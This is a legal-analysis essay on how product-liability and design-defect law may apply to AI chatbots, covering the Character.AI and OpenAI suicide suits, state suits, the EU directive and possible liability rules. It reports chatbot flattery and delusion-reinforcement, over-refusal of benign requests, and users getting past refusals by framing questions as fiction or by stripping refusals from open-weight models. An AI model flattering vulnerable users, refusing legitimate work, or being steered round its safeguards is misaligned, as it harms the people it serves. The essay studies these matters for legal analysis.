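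The main exception is preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no air bag. Federal rules required carmakers to put air bags or other passive restraints in only some of their 1987 cars. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Geier couldn't sue over the missing air bag. Regulators had deliberately chosen a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to compare the devices and win public acceptance. A state-law duty to install air bags in every car would have interfered with that plan.

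Williamson v. Mazda (2011) looked similar but had the opposite outcome. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a seat that had no shoulder belt. A federal rule let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. The Supreme Court unanimously let her family's claim proceed because preserving this choice wasn't an important aim of the rule. Regulators had declined to require shoulder belts there mainly because they thought the benefit didn't justify the cost.

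Whether a claim survives therefore depends on why the regulator left the choice open. NHTSA might eventually let carmakers use either alcohol sensors or cameras to detect impaired drivers. If it did so to find out which works better, a claim that a car should have had the other device would probably fail, as Geier's did. If it instead exempted some vehicles only to save money, a claim over one of them might survive.

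A regulator's decision to require nothing usually doesn't protect a company either. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a claim over a boat engine with no propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to. The law is less clear when Congress has forbidden a requirement. The ban on requiring seat belt interlocks restricts NHTSA and doesn't mention juries, so a carmaker sued for omitting an interlock would have to argue that a verdict against it would defeat the ban's purpose.

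### People whom a block would inconvenience

Lawsuits usually involve people injured because a block was missing, and rarely people whom a block wrongly stopped. In the phone example, the full lockout costs passengers $10 million in lost convenience, but that is only $10 a year per phone, and courts rarely award tort damages for ordinary annoyance.

This can lead a jury to the wrong answer. If the jury leaves out the passengers, the full lockout seems to cost $1 million and prevent $6 million in injuries, a net benefit of $5 million. Counting the passengers turns that into a net loss of $5 million. The jury will meet the injured person, or the family of someone who died, but will hear about the passengers only from the company's lawyers. Even a fair-minded juror may find it hard to compare one child's death with 20 million brief interruptions.

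A company trying to avoid lawsuits has the same incentive. It would have to pay for injuries, but annoying its customers would lose it money only if they bought a different phone. Competition therefore corrects some of the imbalance, but less if every company fears the same lawsuits and installs the same block.

Courts can correct it too. Georgia's list of factors for juries includes convenience and adverse effects. Kiley also expected that most jurors would own or drive cars, so they would understand how a speed governor would burden them. The California Court of Appeal went further and ruled out the claim, largely because of the burden on everyone else. That ruling protects phone users from an excessive lockout, but it also removes any pressure from lawsuits to add the passenger button, which was worth having in the example.

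The law does consider physical injuries caused by a block. If a lockout stopped a passenger from calling an ambulance, or a faulty sensor left a driver stranded in a blizzard, the victim could sue over the block. A company that adds a safeguard therefore has to make it reasonably safe, for instance by letting emergency calls through.

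## How the design-defect test should apply to AI developers

No jury appears to have decided yet whether an AI model had a defective design. Dozens of families and at least ten states have sued chatbot companies, but the few rulings so far came before either side had presented its evidence. Judges still have to work out how a design-defect test used for products like steering columns and phones applies to chatbots.

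### What the judge decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and not a product.

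In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims go ahead. Lawyers disagree about how broadly her order applies. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as confirming that design-defect analysis now applies to AI systems generally, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* takes a similar view. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reads the order as covering only defects in the app's design.

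The narrower reading is right, though Conway did more than let the claim proceed. She held that the app is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app," but not so far as they arise from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia made both kinds of claim. She objected to content, namely sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway treated this second group as design choices, and reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

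A missing refusal is hard to classify as a matter of design or content. A claimant can describe the same failure as a filter the company left out or as a sentence the chatbot should never have written, and under Conway's order the first description is much more likely to succeed. A court could keep the distinction meaningful by asking whether the claimant proposes a general change to the product that engineers could have described and tested before the conversation. If the claimant objects only to one bad answer, the claim is about content.

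The order also has limits unrelated to AI. It doesn't bind other courts, and Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. As Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway couldn't consider what Google did to fix the problems its employees had raised in 2021.

Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the order. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

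### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the 16-year-old's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

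More suits soon followed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses one alleging that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge can manage their shared questions. The National Law Review reports that the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

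By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the families expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco cases were still under way on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described one brought by the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

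In other cases, a ChatGPT user allegedly hurt someone else. Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, Law360).

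One of the few rulings on a lawsuit of this kind was procedural. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on when a federal court should give way to a state court.

The closest verdict so far comes from a social media case. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the $6 million award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The verdict suggests that jurors will hold a company responsible for how its software works, but a feed of other people's posts is different enough from a chatbot that the result predicts little about the OpenAI cases.

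### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls it the first suit of its kind by a state and notes that it also names chief executive Sam Altman. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

The main charge in the October suits is deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

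A deception claim avoids much of the design-defect test because the state has to show that OpenAI's promises were misleading but needn't prove that a better design existed. However, a company can avoid this liability by promising less. OpenAI could stop advertising its safeguards without making teenagers any safer.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, is mostly about how the company develops and tests its models. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, following several cybersecurity incidents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) identifies the legal theory as public nuisance. A court could rule for California without deciding what ChatGPT should refuse to discuss.

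### Speech and Section 230

Section 230, which Snap tried to use as a defense, covers other people's content. It suits a social network much better than a chatbot, which composes its own answers. The Daily Journal states flatly that it doesn't apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases, which is probably right for ordinary conversation. The defense is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and no appeals court has settled which chatbot outputs the law covers. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the defense even for social media in November 2025 and sent three design cases to trial.

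The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, and that damages would restrict that right just as a statute would. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI has made any expressive choice.

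This seems a fragile basis for future cases. If a state banned chatbots from explaining how to get an abortion, most people would see that as controlling what the public can read, whether or not anyone at the company had chosen the words. Courts may well treat much of what chatbots write as speech.

That wouldn't end the lawsuits. Law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some speech has no constitutional protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* describes a different answer from Garcia, who argued that features such as age checks and filters for obscene material wouldn't change the speech the company offered. Her argument works for age checks but is weaker for filters, since filters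 are meant to stop certain words from reaching the user.

The Bloomberg Law article also quotes a critic who worries about liability for the behavior of only "a tiny fraction of the audience." Courts have generally protected books, films and games for this reason. But a publisher prints the same book for everyone and never learns who is reading it, while a chatbot writes for one person, who may have just told it that they want to die. Claims pose less of a threat to authors and film studios when they depend more on information the chatbot already had about the user.

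### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last ground doesn't require proof of carelessness. A business that uses someone else's model could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model.

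The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability and make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue as well. States could keep stronger protections, so the bill wouldn't replace laws like California's.

Congress hasn't passed the bill, which lapses in early January, when the current Congress ends and Durbin retires. Hawley would then need a new partner to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they may not support this bill.

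### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It covers AI systems that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. Developers replace their models so often that most popular chatbots should fall under the new rules fairly soon.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants don't have to identify an alternative design, and the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. They can recover for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. A developer also stays responsible for defects it could have fixed with an update.

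It is also easier to prove a claim. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

The directive's recitals exclude information, such as e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. European courts will therefore face a version of Conway's problem, because someone harmed by a chatbot's answer will have to blame the system that produced it, not just the text. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an altered model probably qualifies, while a company that releases a model to attract paying customers may not.

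### Testing an alternative design

Most American claimants still have to show that a safer design was available. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the objection that this requirement fits language models badly. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it handles others, so it is hard to change one feature alone.

The problem is smaller for safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier or a rule for ending conversations. An expert can run a stored conversation through the system with and without the proposed safeguard, hundreds of times if necessary, and then run a large set of harmless conversations to count the mistaken refusals. Carmakers would have to build and crash real cars to get comparable evidence. But a replay shows only whether the safeguard would have triggered. It can't show how the rest of the conversation would have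 gone, because the person might have replied differently to a different answer.

The court also needs the exact version of the model that the person used. Developers retire models within a year or two and lawsuits take longer, so judges should order companies to preserve that version as soon as a case begins.

### A chatbot that keeps talking with a suicidal minor

One alternative design would switch the chatbot to a restricted mode at the first sign of suicidal thoughts. This is better than ending the conversation, which could leave a frightened teenager alone in a crisis. In restricted mode, the chatbot drops any role-play, refuses to give any information about suicide methods, never advises keeping secrets from family, and offers a direct connection to a crisis counselor. If the danger looks serious, a trained employee reviews the conversation and can contact a parent.

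The technology seems feasible. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, yet the conversations continued. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A claimant could argue from this that the company could detect the danger and knew its safeguards weakened when they mattered most.

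A detector's drawbacks depend on what happens when it flags a user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same rate holds among a million teenage users, or 1,500 a week, and that a detector flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. It would flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, so only 21 percent of its flags would be right.

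Flags this unreliable can justify making a chatbot more careful for an hour, but not phoning 6,350 families. If employees then reviewed the flagged conversations, and confirmed 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the mistaken ones, parents would get about 1,465 calls a week, 83 percent of them justified. The error rates are invented. A jury should judge the two steps separately, because a threshold that is reasonable for making the chatbot more careful would be reckless for calling parents. Some teenagers are in danger from their parents, so the reviewer needs the option of calling someone else.

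Causation will usually be the hardest part to prove. OpenAI's 100 referrals and the complaint's 377 flags are records of what happened in the chat, so they can't establish what would have kept Adam alive. The court would need the complete conversations, his medical history, and testimony on what tends to help teenagers in his situation. A randomized trial of the restricted mode would be much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion.

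Companies' later design changes are also relevant. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. But the claimant can use it to show that the change was feasible if the company denies this. California's state courts, where the OpenAI cases are, allow such evidence more freely in strict liability claims.

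### A chemistry question with lawful and harmful uses

Suppose someone asks a model which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and later uses the answer to hurt a relative. The relative's lawyer might argue that the model should have refused.

Suppose a million people ask this question each year and ten of them intend to poison someone. If the model refuses, nine of the ten find the answer on a product label or through a search engine, so the refusal prevents one poisoning. But one in 100,000 of the other users mixes the products because nobody warned them, which causes ten accidents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how refusing to give safety information can cause more injuries than it prevents.

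For a question about mixing cleaning products, a partial answer is a better alternative design than a full refusal. The model names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after breathing the fumes, but doesn't help anyone produce more gas or confine it. A parent or cleaner still gets all the information they need. A claim that the model should have stopped there is plausible if the model explained how to produce more gas or confine it, but should fail if the model only repeated a product label. For a question about making a nerve agent, a full refusal is still the reasonable design.

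The court would need to know what the answer added beyond a simple search, how the proposed design responds to a few thousand ordinary questions about household chemicals, and what else was in the conversation. If the user had already written that they wanted to poison a relative, the alternative design would only have to refuse when a user states such an intent, which would cause almost no mistaken refusals.

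A company may also learn about a user from outside the conversation. In a stalking case, a woman told OpenAI that a named user was harassing her with material he had made with ChatGPT. Her lawyers accuse the company of continuing to serve someone it knew or should have known was dangerous, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). OpenAI suspended the account in April 2026, and a judge ordered it to stay locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Blocking one account after a detailed complaint inconveniences one person, rather than the millions who could be affected by blocking the same requests from everybody.

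Two federal appeals court rulings about books show how courts might deal with the speech problem. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because product liability doesn't extend to the ideas in a book. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let a claim proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A general-purpose model answering a common question is much closer to the encyclopedia.

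### An open-weight model whose refusals a stranger removed

In the third case, a company releases an open-weight model that refuses to help with hacking. A stranger trains the refusals out and posts the altered version, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital sues the company.

Better refusal training isn't much of an alternative, since the stranger would have removed that too. The company could instead have filtered dangerous material out of the training data. In Moonshot's experiment, filtering cut the model's success rate at exploiting vulnerabilities from 90.5 to 81 percent. If that carried over to real attacks, filtering would have stopped about one in ten otherwise successful attacks (9.5 ÷ 90.5). A civil claimant normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. One in ten falls far short of that standard, even though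 preventing a tenth of successful attacks might be well worthwhile for society.

The alternative that would have worked was to keep the model on the company's own servers, but it is unclear whether that is a different design or a different product. The Supreme Court of Texas remarked in 1995 that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle. People choose open-weight models so they can run them privately, study them and alter them, and all of these users would lose something. A jury should weigh that loss in the same way as it weighs mistaken refusals.

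Robinson, the New York case about the molding machine, also favors the company, because someone else removed the safeguard after the product left the company's control. The hospital has a better argument in a state where courts ask whether the company could foresee the alteration, since people routinely strip the refusals from popular open-weight models. The hospital would still need evidence of which model the criminal used, whether an unaltered model would have been enough, and how much longer the attack would have taken without either.

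The stranger is a more natural defendant but may be anonymous or have no money, which would leave the hospital with nobody to recover damages from. Even so, one hospital's lawsuit is a poor way to decide whether anyone should release a model with dangerous abilities. Nobody can recall the weights after a verdict, so that decision has to come before release, probably from a legislature or regulator that can test the model.

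### Making developers pay for any harmful answer

The simplest rule that courts or legislatures could adopt in place of the alternative-design test would make the developer pay whenever a model's answer contributes to an injury. Florida's attorney general has proposed a similar rule, with heavy fines and payments to victims when a chatbot plays a role in a crime (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

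The argument for this rule is that the developer profits from the model, understands it best and can spread the cost of injuries over millions of customers. A grieving family wouldn't have to hire engineers to design a better chatbot. The developer would also have a reason to look for safeguards that no outsider has thought of.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm an answer does while receiving very little of the benefit. Suppose an answer about medicine is worth $2 to the person who asks, and one such answer in a million leads to a $1 million injury, an average cost of $1 per answer. People are better off if the model answers, but a developer that earns one cent per answer and pays $1 in damages will make the model refuse. It could raise its prices, but most users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so refusing the whole subject is easier. Strict liability makes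 more sense for answers with few lawful uses, where pushing developers toward refusal does little damage.

### Copying the safeguards of other developers

A court could instead ask whether comparable developers had a safeguard that the defendant lacked. That is fairly easy to prove, and a rival's working product is good evidence that the safeguard was feasible and that customers would tolerate it. Developers would also know roughly what the law required.

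Under this approach, no chatbot company would be liable for a danger that all of them ignored. Judges have long recognized this weakness. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios and lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The rule can also push developers to restrict too much. Character.AI described its restrictions on minors as, in many respects, "more conservative than our peers." If juries treated the most cautious company as the standard, other developers would face pressure to copy each new restriction, whether or not it worked. A lawyer could point to Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 92 percent of attempts at benign biology prompts in one test, and ask why a competitor's model refused less often. Juries should therefore treat common practice as evidence of what is feasible, but still ask how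 many legitimate requests it blocks.

### Punishing designs that encourage harm

The Snapchat cases suggest a narrower rule: developers are liable when their design encourages dangerous behavior. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids." Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of flattering users and imitating human emotion to build dependency.

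This rule is appealing because developers can fix such a design without blocking anyone's questions. A chatbot can stop praising a bad plan and still discuss it. OpenAI showed that this kind of fix is at least partly feasible when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Like removing Snapchat's speed filter, a change like this takes very little away from users.

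Encouragement is hard to define, though. People like chatbots partly for their memory and warm manner, and a lonely person may benefit from both. The company may not have intended the flattery either, since a model can learn to flatter because users rate agreeable answers highly. A claimant should have to show that the company knew or should have known that a particular feature was harming vulnerable users, and that it could have changed the feature. Even then, the rule wouldn't cover a model that explains how to make a weapon without urging anyone to use it.

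### Excusing developers when users evade a safeguard

Developers would prefer a rule that they owe nothing when someone deliberately gets around a working safeguard, and OpenAI's misuse defense in Raine resembles that rule. A person who works hard to defeat a safeguard should bear some responsibility, and a developer that could never escape liability would have less reason to invest in good safeguards.

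It is hard to decide what counts as a "working" safeguard. If a teenager can get past a refusal by saying that the question is for a story, the safeguard isn't working in any useful sense, and the developer should have expected the bypass. A developer like Anthropic, whose outside testers found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5, has a much better claim to be excused. The defense should depend on how much effort the bypass took, preferably as measured by independent testers before the injury, and on whether the developer fixed known bypasses promptly.

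Liability should also depend on who was hurt. When an adult evades a safeguard and injures only themselves, reducing or refusing compensation is at least consistent with how courts treat other kinds of misuse. But when a criminal evades it and injures a bystander, the bystander has done nothing to justify reducing their compensation. The criminal should pay too, but that does not excuse a developer who left open a bypass that took one sentence and would have cost little to fix.
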